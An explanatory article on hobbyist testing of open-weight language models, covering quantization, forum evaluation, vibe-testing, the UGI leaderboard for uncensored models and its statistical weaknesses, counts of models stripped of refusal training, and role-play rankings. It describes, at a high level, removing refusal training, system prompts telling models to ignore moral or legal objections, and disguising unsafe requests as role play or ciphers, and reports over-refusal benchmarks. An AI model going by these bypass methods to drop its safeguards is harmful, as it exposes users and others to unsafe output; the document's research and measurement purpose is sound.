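# Community leaderboards and informal testing of open-weight AI models by hobbyists

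## Who tests open models at home, and how

Casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry download open-weight language models, run them on their own computers, measure how they behave, and publish the results. They post leaderboards, vote counts, tables of measurements and long forum threads. Some rank models by how readily they answer requests, or by how well they write fiction and play a character. Others measure how compression affects a model, expose false claims about a model's origin or quality, or look for signs that a model's training data included the test questions.

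An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the code to run them they make up the working model. The alternative is to use a model through an API, where the model stays on a company's server and the user sends and receives text.

Advocates of open release argue that published weights let outsiders check a model without relying on the developer's claims. Hobbyists try to do this on their own hardware, so their attempts are a fair test of that argument.

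### Getting a model onto a home computer

The main obstacle is memory. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes, while a good consumer graphics card holds 24. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a typical conversion divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block its own scale, and rounds every weight to one of 16 steps on that scale. The 32-billion-weight model then takes up about 20 gigabytes and fits on the card. The rounding makes the copy differ from the original, usually slightly but sometimes more.

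Most quantized copies for home use are in a file format called GGUF. Labels such as Q4_K_M and Q8_0 in the file name give the compression scheme and the approximate number of bits per weight, here four and eight. The format comes from llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary machines. In *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) recalled that Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and that within weeks Georgi Gerganov had it working on a MacBook. Willison had expected to wait years for a useful model on his own computer. Gerganov's original notes, quoted in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026), set the goal as 4-bit quantization on a MacBook and warned that he had written the code in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. Most popular programs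 for local use, including Ollama and LM Studio, now run models with llama.cpp.

Most of the files are on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets for anyone to download. The company reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted 176,000 public GGUF models in a post that appears to date from May 2026. New ones arrived at a rate of about 5,100 a month over the winter and about 9,200 a month in March and April.

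Independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face, and many of them specialize in quantizing and redistributing other people's models. One of them, Unsloth, had become the third-largest source of derivative models on the site by summer 2026, behind Alibaba's Qwen family and Google, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quoted. Home testers are therefore often running a stranger's conversion, and a bad result may come from the conversion rather than the original model.

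Hobbyists who test open models discuss them mainly on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum. It is named after Meta's LLaMA model but has long covered any model that people can run locally. By April 2025 it ranked among the largest 1% of Reddit's forums.

### What the weights give a tester, and what stays hidden

A downloaded model stays the same, while a company can change the model behind an API without changing its name, and users may find out only when something stops working. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, quotes an early ChatGPT user whose prompts stopped giving reliable results after unrequested updates. Another member reported wildly different outputs from one API for an identical prompt. A tester with a local copy can repeat last year's test on the same model. Two strangers can also compare checksums (short codes computed from a file's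 contents) to confirm that they are using the same file before they argue about results.

Testers who run a model at home can also read its full token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and the software then picks one. An API usually returns only the chosen text, or at most the probabilities of a few leading candidates. With the full list, a tester can detect differences between two versions of a model that the text alone would not show, because both can choose the same word even when the probabilities behind the choice differ considerably.

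Hobbyists can also compare the weights themselves. If a newly announced model's weights match an older model's almost everywhere, the new one is probably a fine-tune (an existing model with some further training) or a merge (a combination of the weights of several models). Chatting with the model through an API would give less direct evidence of this. Hobbyists can also change the weights, for instance to undo the training that makes a model refuse requests, which produces what the community calls an uncensored model.

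Most open-weight developers do not publish their training data, though a few projects, such as OLMo, release it along with their code. Lee and colleagues found that some members of r/LocalLLaMA refuse to call a model "open source" unless outsiders can rebuild it from its data and code. More pragmatic members replied that hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model anyway, and one called the source of such models "economically useless" next to the weights. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to use a model, but it works less well for someone who wants to test one. Without the data, testers cannot look up whether it included a benchmark's questions, so they have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

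A second limit is that people run the same model file with different software. Before a prompt reaches the weights, it passes through a client program, a template that marks who is speaking, and an inference engine, often written by different people. In March 2026, explaining why people struggled to find local models that worked well with coding agents, Gerganov warned that whatever a user observes is very probably "still broken in some subtle way along that chain" (reposted in Willison, 2026). The threads that Lee and colleagues collected include one about a faulty conversion of Llama 3 to GGUF and another about stray spaces at the end of prompts. In one exchange, a commenter told a tester that there was surely a bug "either in your benchmark, or in the loader, or in the quantization code". A low score from a home test is weak evidence against a model until someone has ruled out such faults.

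### What happens in the forum

In December 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that he trusted pretty much only two evaluations of language models, Chatbot Arena and the comments section of r/LocalLLaMA. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By April 2025, Arena was under criticism for letting companies try out many variants of a model and publish only the winner, and Karpathy was proposing OpenRouter's rankings instead, as Willison noted. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models and ranks the models by use. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that OpenRouter's data cover only models it serves through its API, so they leave out the models hobbyists run on their home computers.

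Karpathy had treated the comments section of r/LocalLLaMA as a way to evaluate models. Lee and colleagues studied what people do there and presented their work at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They gathered 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to sort the posts into topics by similarity of wording. They selected 23 topics relevant to their questions, took the most-commented posts in each, and dropped threads that were only about closed models or hardware problems. One researcher then read the sample and labelled what people were doing in it, discussing the labels with the team.

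Lee and colleagues report two different sizes for that sample, first 134 posts and 2,270 comments, then a page later 124 posts and 14,813 comments. The smaller number of comments could be those that received a label, out of all the comments under the chosen posts, but the paper does not explain the difference, and this would not account for the ten missing posts. The study is still useful as a description of what members do, but it is a poor basis for statements about how often they do it.

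Lee and colleagues found what they call an evaluation gap. Volunteers published quantized copies of models, often without any standard measurement of quality, so people who downloaded a 4-bit or 8-bit file could not tell how far it fell short of the original.

Members noticed, and asked: some of the labelled comments do nothing but ask whether a benchmark for the new file exists.

Community members were also quick to attack results that looked too good. When somebody posted impressive benchmark scores, experienced members accused them of picking favourable tasks, or named things the model still got wrong despite its good average. Others reported that a much-praised model had failed their own private tests. Authors who were criticised in this way usually ran further evaluations or released an improved version. This is a fast form of peer review, but it depends on the right person happening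 to read the thread.

Members sometimes pooled their measurements too. In one case a member compared several quantization levels of a single model, and others added results until the thread covered 8-bit, 6-bit, 5-bit and 4-bit copies. In a typical contribution, a commenter ran a Q4_K_M copy of Qwen2.5-14B on computer-science questions, following the original poster's method but using LM Studio instead of Ollama, and got 268 of 410 right, or 65.37%. With 410 questions, chance alone can move such a score by four or five percentage points in either direction, so one run cannot separate a 4-bit copy from a 5-bit copy unless the damage is large. Having several people run the same questions would help, provided that they also used the same software, which this commenter did not.

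Pooling of this sort also looks rare. Lee and colleagues counted four comments labeled as adding data to somebody else's post, and 101 labeled as sharing personal experience. The 5,647 people in the sample were 9.2% of everyone who commented on the forum in the period. The median member wrote one comment there, and three quarters wrote no more than two. So the "comments section" that Karpathy trusted was, at least in these busy threads, a small core of regulars and many people who commented once to give their impression of a model.

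### Testing by feel

A user's impression of a model has some value. Willison complained at the end of 2023 that he could not tell from any benchmark whether a model "feels" right for a task, and that he needed a few weeks with each one to learn its strengths. Few people can spend that long on many models, and Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model on its site lasts about six weeks on average. Most hobbyists rely instead on a quick impression from a handful of favourite prompts.

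The community calls this vibe-testing. To find out what it involves, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, recruited through sites such as X and Reddit, for *From Feelings to Metrics*. Of the respondents, 82% had tested models informally with their own prompts, and 86% had at some point used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and reading two models' answers side by side. Respondents judged answers by correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and how well the answer fitted their way of working (41%).

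These percentages come from a small and unusual group. Almost half were AI specialists, nearly all the rest had technical backgrounds, and people who answer a survey about testing models are likely to test them. The 86% figure also doesn't show whether the benchmark or the feeling was wrong in each case. To investigate this, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, and concluded that vibe-testers adapt both their prompts and their judging criteria to themselves. They then built one experiment around the prompts and another around the criteria.

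The researchers took programming problems from standard benchmarks and invented four users, from a beginning student to an advanced developer, each with a list of what they value in an answer. A language model rewrote the problems as each user might phrase them. Two models answered, and a panel of language models, sometimes including the two being compared, chose the answer that user would prefer. If only one answer passed the problem's automatic tests, it won outright.

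One pairing compared GPT-5.1, which OpenAI offers through an API, with gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open-weight model from the same company. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons on the original benchmark prompts, 6% on a neutral rewording that said nothing about the user, and 77% on the rewritten prompts. The judges applied the beginner's criteria all three times, so the difference came from the prompts. The criteria mattered at least as much. GPT-5.1 won 91% on the original prompts when the judges' instructions contained the advanced developer's preferences instead. Itzhak and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while gpt-oss-20b explained everything like a tutor.

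The jump from 3% to 77% should be treated with some caution. GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts and was also one of the judges of its own answers, although the results were mostly similar when a Qwen model did the rewriting. Six graduate students checked a small set of verdicts on other pairs of models. They agreed with the machine judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the rewritten ones, and the check was inconclusive. The evidence for the gap between the beginner and the advanced developer is stronger because it doesn't depend on rewritten prompts. That gap is also the bigger problem for forum readers, because two hobbyists can run the same prompts on the same two files, report opposite winners, and both be right about their own needs. A comment that names the better model without giving the prompts and the purpose leaves out most of the information a stranger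 would need to use it.

People's impressions of a model also drift over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards have risen, using votes from Chatbot Arena, where a changing public judged the same fixed versions of models over many months without knowing which model they were judging. If so, a complaint that a model has got worse may reflect a change in the person complaining. With an API it is hard to tell, because the company may really have changed the model. Somebody who has kept the old model file and a few saved answers can rerun the prompts under the same settings and software and compare the new answers with the saved ones.

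## Rankings of how readily a model answers

Some hobbyists choose a model largely by how seldom it refuses requests. The UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, scores models on this and on how much they know about the subjects that tend to provoke refusals. One person runs it under the name DontPlanToEnd. In an early snapshot of the project's files (DontPlanToEnd's *UGI-Leaderboard*), a single contributor had made all 331 changes. The project had 283 likes then and about 1,800 by June 2026, when DontPlanToEnd was still updating it and receiving requests to test new models.

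### The early test

The early version had roughly 65 questions and tasks in five subjects: activities people generally frown on, internet knowledge ranging from the professional to the deviant, statistics on uncomfortable topics, offensive stories and jokes, and political or social controversies. A model's UGI score was its average across the five subjects. A model earned credit on factual questions only for correct answers, so refusals and wrong answers affected the total in much the same way. A few items had little to do with censorship, such as one that gave the model about 300 of a person's anime ratings and asked it to predict that person's ratings of other titles.

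DontPlanToEnd typed the prompts by hand and kept the questions private so that nobody could train a model on them. Most questions came with a short system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's first message, telling the model to answer accurately and disregard moral or legal objections. DontPlanToEnd added it to avoid penalizing models for not doing something nobody had asked them to do. The instruction backfired with a few models. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, refused to follow it and so came out more censored than it would have otherwise.

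The downloadable models ran as compressed Q4_K_M copies, partly because most people at home use compressed models and partly to limit the cost of testing models with as many as 405 billion weights. DontPlanToEnd had the impression that compression had little effect on willingness and only a small effect on the UGI score, but published no measurements of either.

The leaderboard has a second, narrower score, W/10, for "willingness out of ten". It measures how far a tester can push a model before it refuses, departs from its instructions or adds an ethical disclaimer. In *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, Hampetiudo asked for a combined average. DontPlanToEnd explained that W/10 and I/10, an intelligence score, each used a subset of the UGI questions, and that the two did not average out to the UGI score. The W/10 subset contained the questions that best separated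 willing models from unwilling ones.

A model can score high on UGI and low on W/10 because most of the UGI points came from questions outside the willingness subset, so a knowledgeable model could earn them while failing nearly everything in the subset. DontPlanToEnd gave two examples of how this might happen. A model may supply plenty of accurate sensitive information but refuse to assemble it into something it treats as dangerous, or it may answer correctly and then add a paragraph on why the question was immoral. Conversely, a small model that complies with every request but knows little gets a high W/10 and a modest UGI score. W/10 is therefore the better score to sort by for somebody who wants a model that won't lecture them, while UGI is the first score to check for correct answers on awkward subjects.

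### The revision

In late 2024 DontPlanToEnd announced a rebuild of the leaderboard in a discussion thread, *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*. Software would enter the prompts, which had been typed by hand. DontPlanToEnd also planned to drop multiple-choice questions, because a model could guess the answers, and to add more questions unrelated to censorship. The test copies would move from Q4_K_M to the larger Q8_0, because DontPlanToEnd thought open models should be at their best when compared with closed ones. DontPlanToEnd wavered between Q8_0 and the smaller Q6_K, since a 405-billion-weight model takes up about 432 gigabytes in Q8_0 and 333 in Q6_K.

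The hardest choice was whether the system prompt should tell the model to be uncensored. Leaving that instruction out would miss some of what a model could do, but including it would make the ranking depend on the wording, and anyone who used a different prompt, or none, could fairly say that the ranking didn't match their experience. Testing everything both ways would have meant halving the number of questions. DontPlanToEnd provisionally decided to calculate the main UGI score without the instruction and to report two willingness scores, one without it and one with it, as a "what if".

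DontPlanToEnd stopped adding models because writing the new questions took so long, according to *Model Testing Paused During Update Transition*. The plan was to double or triple the size of the test, then retest enough models to fill a table. Old and new scores for the same model are not comparable, because the new test uses new questions, a different system prompt and less compressed copies of the models.

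The revised leaderboard groups its UGI questions into hazardous topics, entertainment, and social and political subjects. General knowledge has its own score, NatInt (for "natural intelligence"). As planned, W/10 has two components, but they are divided differently than the plan described. One covers outright refusals, and the other covers replies in which the model doesn't refuse but still strays from the instructions.

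In January 2026, a secondhand report listed UGI scores of 68.75 for xAI's Grok-4-0709 and 67.93 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Neither model is an uncensored fine-tune, which is consistent with a score that rewards knowledge as well as willingness to answer. If the new test has between 130 and 195 equally weighted questions, as the plan implied, one or two answers would account for the 0.82-point gap between the models.

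### What eleven questions can show

One commenter in the planning thread had tested Tiger Gemma v2 and UnslopNemo v2 and could not make sense of their W/10 scores. Tiger Gemma v2 seemed uncensored but scored 8.5, while UnslopNemo v2 refused more but scored 10. DontPlanToEnd found this hard to diagnose and mentioned the system prompt, chat template, model settings and small number of questions as possible causes.

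Another commenter, AphidHf, reasoned that there were probably only eleven questions, because the published W/10 scores were all rounded multiples of 10/11. Ten passes out of eleven gives 9.1, nine gives 8.2 and eight gives 7.3. DontPlanToEnd neither confirmed nor disputed the figure. Eleven questions would not produce the 8.5 that the other commenter quoted unless some gave partial credit, so the figure is only a good guess.

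AphidHf recommended publishing a Wilson score interval with each result. The idea is to treat the questions as a sample from the much larger set of requests that somebody might make, and to calculate which underlying pass rates are compatible with the result. For a model that passes a share p of n questions, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The more familiar margin of error, p plus or minus a multiple of √(p(1 − p)/n), shrinks to nothing when a model passes everything, as if eleven successes proved that it would never refuse. The extra terms in Wilson's formula prevent this. For a model that passes 11 of 11, the top line is 1 + 0.175 ± 0.175 and the divisor is 1.349, so the interval runs from 74% to 100%.

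| Questions passed | W/10 | 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 of 11 | 10 | 74% to 100% |
| 10 of 11 | 9.1 | 62% to 98% |
| 9 of 11 | 8.2 | 52% to 95% |
| 8 of 11 | 7.3 | 43% to 90% |

A model with a perfect score might therefore refuse one in four requests of the same general kind. AphidHf exaggerated slightly in saying that a model with an 80% chance of passing each question was "pretty likely" to pass all eleven by luck. The chance is about 9% (0.8 to the power of 11). On a leaderboard with hundreds of entries, though, that is enough to put quite a few undeserved 10s at the top.

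DontPlanToEnd was puzzled by the request for error bars. Every model got the same questions, the settings were close to deterministic, and a model usually gave the same answers when asked again. Since there was no random sample, DontPlanToEnd didn't see what a standard deviation would measure.

AphidHf replied by imagining another DontPlanToEnd, in another reality, who writes the same test with new questions on the same topics, and asked how likely a model that got 9.1 on the real test would be to get 10 on that one. AphidHf also asked what the deterministic settings were for. Such settings are usually meant to let other people repeat a test, but nobody else could repeat this one because the questions were private.

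If the claim is only that one model passed more of these eleven questions than another, the objection is correct and there's no uncertainty to report. But people use W/10 to predict how a model will treat their own requests, which are not on the test, and for that purpose AphidHf is right. If anything, the interval is too narrow, because Wilson's formula assumes independent random draws, whereas DontPlanToEnd wrote the questions and then picked the ones that separated models best. Models also tend to pass or fail questions on neighbouring subjects together, so eleven of them provide less information than eleven unrelated questions would.

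The test can't separate a 7.3 from a 10 with 95% confidence, although AphidHf thought it could. Both models faced the same questions, so the comparison rests on the questions where their results differ. A model with 10 passed everything and a model with 7.3 failed three, so they differ on exactly three questions. If the two were equally willing, each difference would be equally likely to favor either model, and all three would favor the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. This is an exact two-sided sign test, for which the usual threshold is 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing and treats the results as two separate samples, gives 0.21. Under the sign test, a model would have to fail six of the eleven questions, for a W/10 of 4.5, before its difference from a perfect score passed the threshold.

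Adding questions makes the scores more precise, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of questions. AphidHf estimated that it takes about 400 questions to fix the first digit of such a score and 40,000 to fix the second, which is right for a pass rate near one half. This means 400 questions give a W/10 score to the nearest whole point and 40,000 give it to the nearest tenth, the precision that the leaderboard displayed. AphidHf also proposed putting each question to a model eight times, which takes little extra time because graphics cards process batches efficiently. That would show whether a model is consistent, but it would not broaden the narrow choice of questions.

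Intervals like these make a table much easier to interpret. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), a study of when AI agents intervene in public forums, gives one for how often each model takes no action when it has no policy to follow. Claude Opus 4.7 took no action 51.5% of the time, plus or minus 6.9 points, and GPT-5.5 did so 40.5% of the time, plus or minus 1.9, so those two differ. GPT-5.4 at 12.6% and OpenAI's Codex agent at 12.3% cannot be distinguished, because Codex's margin is more than five points. Claude's 6.9-point margin corresponds to about 200 trials, roughly 18 times AphidHf's count for W/10.

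AphidHf suggested sorting the leaderboard by the lower bound of each interval instead of by the average. An 8.9 from a hundred questions would then rank above a 9.0 from ten, because its lower bound is about 81%, compared with about 60% for the 9.0.

Ranking by the raw average matters more when people build models from the results. The user v000000 published an experimental merge of some of the best 8-billion-weight models in each category of the leaderboard, and DontPlanToEnd asked mradermacher, a prolific maker of quantized copies, for smaller versions of it. This was not cheating, since nobody had seen the questions, but the winner of a category on a short test is often a good model that also happened to get questions that suited it. When the merge is tested on the same questions, it can keep some of that advantage, and its score will then be better than its behaviour on new requests.

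### Scores built from other scores

The old intelligence score, I/10, had a different fault, which AphidHf called circular analysis. DontPlanToEnd had averaged the results of the UGI questions that correlated most strongly with the number of weights in a model. Larger models generally know more, so these questions seemed likely to test knowledge. But a score made of questions that large models do well on will rank those models highly whether or not they are clever, and AphidHf named Grok and Falcon as large models that were not.

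Suppose 100 models answer 65 questions and every result is pure noise. Each question will still correlate with model size by chance, typically by about 0.1 in either direction. The average of the ten questions with the highest correlations will correlate with size at roughly 0.5. Real questions do measure something, so the distortion in I/10 was presumably milder. But DontPlanToEnd had selected for a correlation with size, so that correlation was not evidence that the score worked.

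I/10 also fell when a model refused, because almost every question on the test was meant to provoke refusals. DontPlanToEnd accepted both points, explained that the score was added after many models had already been tested, and promised a separate set of ordinary questions for the next version. AphidHf had suggested an easier fix: count refusals separately and calculate intelligence only from the questions a model answered. AphidHf noted that this could also give misleading scores. If ChatGPT refused 62 of 65 questions and got the other three right, it would score 100%, and the Wilson interval for three out of three runs from 44% to 100%.

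A smaller leaderboard modelled on UGI mixes willingness to answer with intelligence even more than UGI does. Its author grades answers to 25 private questions by hand, giving each up to four points, and a refusal often gets zero for everything, including intelligence. The "intelligence" column therefore partly measures willingness to answer.

The same double counting affects the *UGI Index*, a ranking that another Hugging Face user, darkc0de, calculates from DontPlanToEnd's published scores. The formula is

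UGI Index = (3 × UGI + 2 × NatInt + 1 × Writing) × W/10

Two invented models show how much W/10 affects the index. Model A has a UGI score of 60, a NatInt of 40, a Writing score of 50 and a W/10 of 5. Its bracket is 180 + 80 + 50 = 310, which is multiplied by W/10 to give an index of 1,550. Model B has lower UGI, NatInt and Writing scores of 40, 25 and 40, but a W/10 of 10. Its bracket is 120 + 50 + 40 = 210, and its index is 2,100. Model A would need a W/10 of about 6.8 to match it. A model with a W/10 of zero has an index of zero, whatever its other scores.

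Multiplying by W/10 makes W/10 the most powerful term in the formula, and under the old test it was also the noisiest. On an eleven-question test, one more failure would take model B from 2,100 to 1,911. A refusal also lowers a model's score twice, because it reduces the UGI score inside the bracket as well as W/10. The weighting is deliberate, as darkc0de wants obedience above all and calls the formula a personal "rule of thumb" for choosing a model to run at home. The page has a slider for the user's memory and estimates a model's size at 0.6 gigabytes per billion parameters. The ranking is a sensible way to choose a model for someone who shares darkc0de's priorities, but its order depends heavily on a weighting that nobody has tested against users' experience.

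A long reply in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Top 5 models i can run with my hardware*, recommends using the leaderboard only as a filter for refusals when picking three to five candidates, then trying each one on one's own prompts with the same software, template and compression level. This is one anonymous person's advice, but it makes statistical sense, because a short test can identify models that refuse constantly even when it can't rank the others.

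### Other tests of willingness

Academic researchers have built larger tests of the same behaviour and published more of the details. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page describes a test of 31 models on 450 unsafe requests, in which human annotators labelled each reply as compliance or refusal. The requests also appear in other forms, such as role play, slang or a cipher, because a model that refuses a plain request may accept a disguised one. The released sample holds 7,200 labelled responses, so anyone can look up how a given model responded to a given request, which is impossible with UGI's private questions. Eight of the 31 models either complied with every item they received or refused every one, so the data set no upper limit on how extreme those models are, and the same is true of a model with a W/10 of 10.

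OR-Bench, short for Over-Refusal Benchmark, counts a refusal against a model if the prompt is harmless but touches on a sensitive subject, and in its favour if the prompt is toxic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page covers a subset with 26 models and 150 prompts of each kind per model. A hobbyist annoyed by needless refusals would want a model that does well on the harmless prompts, but might not care about the toxic ones, or might prefer that the model refused them. W/10 doesn't help with that choice because it rewards compliance throughout. OR-Bench's method of detecting refusals is also crude. A program looks for typical refusal phrases, so a reply that dodges the question without using any of them counts as an answer.

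In 2025, a developer known as xlr8harder launched SpeechMap, which asks models to write arguments on contested political subjects, including criticism of governments. An LLM judge sorts the replies into full answers, evasions and refusals. Unlike DontPlanToEnd, xlr8harder publishes the questions and replies, so readers can check the judge's individual decisions. SpeechMap covers a narrower subject than UGI, so a model that will argue any political position may still refuse many of the requests that UGI's users care about.

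The same developer has also given models equivalent requests in English and Chinese to criticize the Chinese government. Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen, complied much more readily in English. A hobbyist who tests a Chinese model only in English, as most members of an English-speaking forum would, could reasonably conclude that it is uncensored, but this would be wrong for half of its likely users.

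DontPlanToEnd also planned to add a different kind of political test to the revised leaderboard, one that would place each model on a scale of opinion. The first idea was the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire with two axes, but commenters pressed for tests with more. Models often avoid such questions by saying that an AI has no political views. DontPlanToEnd found that GPT and Claude would answer if the system prompt allowed only four replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and leaned toward leaving out a neutral option so that models could not use it to refuse. This gets an answer from every model, but the answer may have little to do with what the model writes when a user asks an open question about politics. SpeechMap comes closer to testing that because it asks models to write the text itself.

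### How many uncensored models there are

A single tester cannot keep up with the supply of models. In *Is it just me*, BigHuggyD joked that the leaderboard seemed to be ending. DontPlanToEnd replied that it wasn't, but that there was no time to test hundreds of models, and welcomed individual requests. The ranking therefore depends partly on which models people request.

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs tried to count the models that people have deliberately stripped of their refusal training. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had uploaded. They found 17,727 candidates, and OpenAI's GPT-5 discarded 30% of these as false hits. The remaining models, from January 2024 to early March 2026, included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed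 copies of such models, about 2.4 copies for each original.

Production of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after November 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work. Even if DontPlanToEnd's software tested ten models a day, it would need more than a month to test one month's originals, without counting the compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts produced uncensored models, and most of them published only one, while three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest of the three, with 2,905 copies, was mradermacher, the account DontPlanToEnd had asked for copies of the merge. Another, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models.

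These figures count repositories (pages on the site), and several repositories can hold the same weights. GPT-5 reviewed the candidates once, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, so we don't know how many models it wrongly included or excluded. The search also left out other hosting sites and private collections. The counts are accurate enough to show that there are thousands of these models and that the number is growing quickly, but not to support comparisons based on differences of a few percent.

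An earlier count of originals and copies together was much higher for its date, mainly because it used a broader definition. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted any model that lacks proper safeguards and can produce harmful content. Hugging Face had some 700,000 models by June 2024, and each took at least ten minutes to install, so testing them all was impractical. The researchers instead mapped 17,104 models, showing which were derived from which, and on what data. Starting from 1,218 models already known to be uncensored, software identified others that probably were too, bringing the count to 11,598.

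Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 of these 11,598 models, and all 84 were uncensored by their definition. The Wilson interval for that result starts at 96%, so few of the 11,598 are likely to be mistakes. The definition affects the count more, because it includes base models, which have learned to continue text but have never had refusal training. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, accounts for more than 19 million downloads. It had no refusal training to remove, so 10a Labs, which counted only deliberate changes, would not have classed it as an original uncensored model. The 11,598 are about two thirds of the models on the map, but the map covered only a small part of Hugging Face, so this fraction is not a reliable estimate of their share of the whole site.

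*Uncensored Open-weight Models* cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj that measured how readily a selection of models, drawn from 8,608 uncensored ones, answered unsafe requests. They complied with 74.1% of the requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models. The "uncensored" label is therefore usually informative, but a model that carries it may still refuse about a quarter of unsafe requests. Someone choosing between two such models has to test them or find someone who has.

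## Rankings of role-play and creative writing

In role-play, the user writes one character's part and the model writes everybody else's, sometimes for hundreds of messages. Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark (2026), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter and found that role-play made up 52% of the tokens open-weight models processed there, compared with 15% to 20% for programming.

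Role-play and creative writing are also hard to score. Unlike a program that can be run against tests, a reply in character has no right answer, and readers want different things from it. Itzhak and colleagues showed that two models can swap places when the judging criteria change from one user's to another's, even for code, where some answers are wrong. Faults in fiction also tend to appear late. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of model output, describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. In *Long-term behavioral studies of language models*, EshAlora, a hobbyist who tests models on long stories, points out that novelists have no equivalent of the compiler that catches a programmer's mistakes at once.

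Role-play is easier to grade when it has a rulebook. D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters* has models run fantasy adventures under a published set of game rules, and ordinary code checks whether they finish the adventure cleanly and make the correct rulings. In late 2026 Grok 4.7 scored 95, Gemini 4 Neon 93 and Claude Opus 5.5 92, while the small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 69. But a model could get every ruling right and still be a dull game master, and most role-play has no rulebook. To rank models for that kind of role-play, people rely on blind votes, LLM judges, text statistics or usage counts.

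### Blind votes

The voting method comes from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which reveals the two models' names only after the vote. The site collected about 4,700 valid votes in its first week, and LMSYS converted them into Elo ratings like those of chess players. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the later ratings as coefficients of a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single number R and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference between two of them:

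P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software then looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. If A leads B by 50 points, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10 to that power is about 0.75, so A should win 1/1.75 of the votes, or about 57%. B should still win about 43%, even though a 50-point lead can look decisive in a sorted table. A would need a 400-point lead to win ten votes out of eleven.

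Giving each model a single rating relies on the strong assumption that voters have similar tastes. If half the voters love ornate prose and the other half can't stand it, an ornate model ends up with much the same rating as one that everybody finds average, even though no voter finds the ornate model average.

RP-Bench, a project by a hobbyist who goes by LeviTheWeasel, ranks models on role-play. In its first experiment, people compared single replies from two models to the same scene. The 338 voters cast 2,013 votes, of which 1,857 remained after the project filtered out suspicious ones. The ratings of the eleven models range from 1472 to 1534, which implies that the best would beat the worst only 59% of the time. The 95% intervals are about 260 points wide, so the top models are tied.

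Those intervals may be too wide, but the top six models would be tied even with narrower ones. Treating each of the roughly 340 votes per model as an independent coin toss would give a margin of about 37 points either way, and the six are within 21 points of each other. They include Gemma 4 26B, which fits on a home graphics card in a 4-bit copy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is available only through servers run by Anthropic and its partners. A hobbyist could reasonably take this as good news about small models if single replies were a good guide to role-play.

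### Votes on whole conversations

RP-Bench's second experiment gives reason to doubt that they are. This time 116 people read entire 12-turn dialogues and cast 434 votes, covering 167 of the 190 possible pairings of 20 models. The dialogues started from 20 scenarios designed to bring out failures. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with a score of 1626, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1568 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1564. None of these three had been in the first experiment. The eleven models in both experiments did as follows.

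| Model | Rating on single replies | Rating on whole dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1534 | 1519 |
| Mistral Small Creative | 1534 | 1536 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1529 | 1372 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1517 | 1487 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1514 | 1437 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1513 | 1550 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 1493 | 1411 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1492 | 1491 |
| GLM 4.7 | 1490 | 1508 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1483 | 1483 |
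| GPT-4.1 | 1472 | 1552 |

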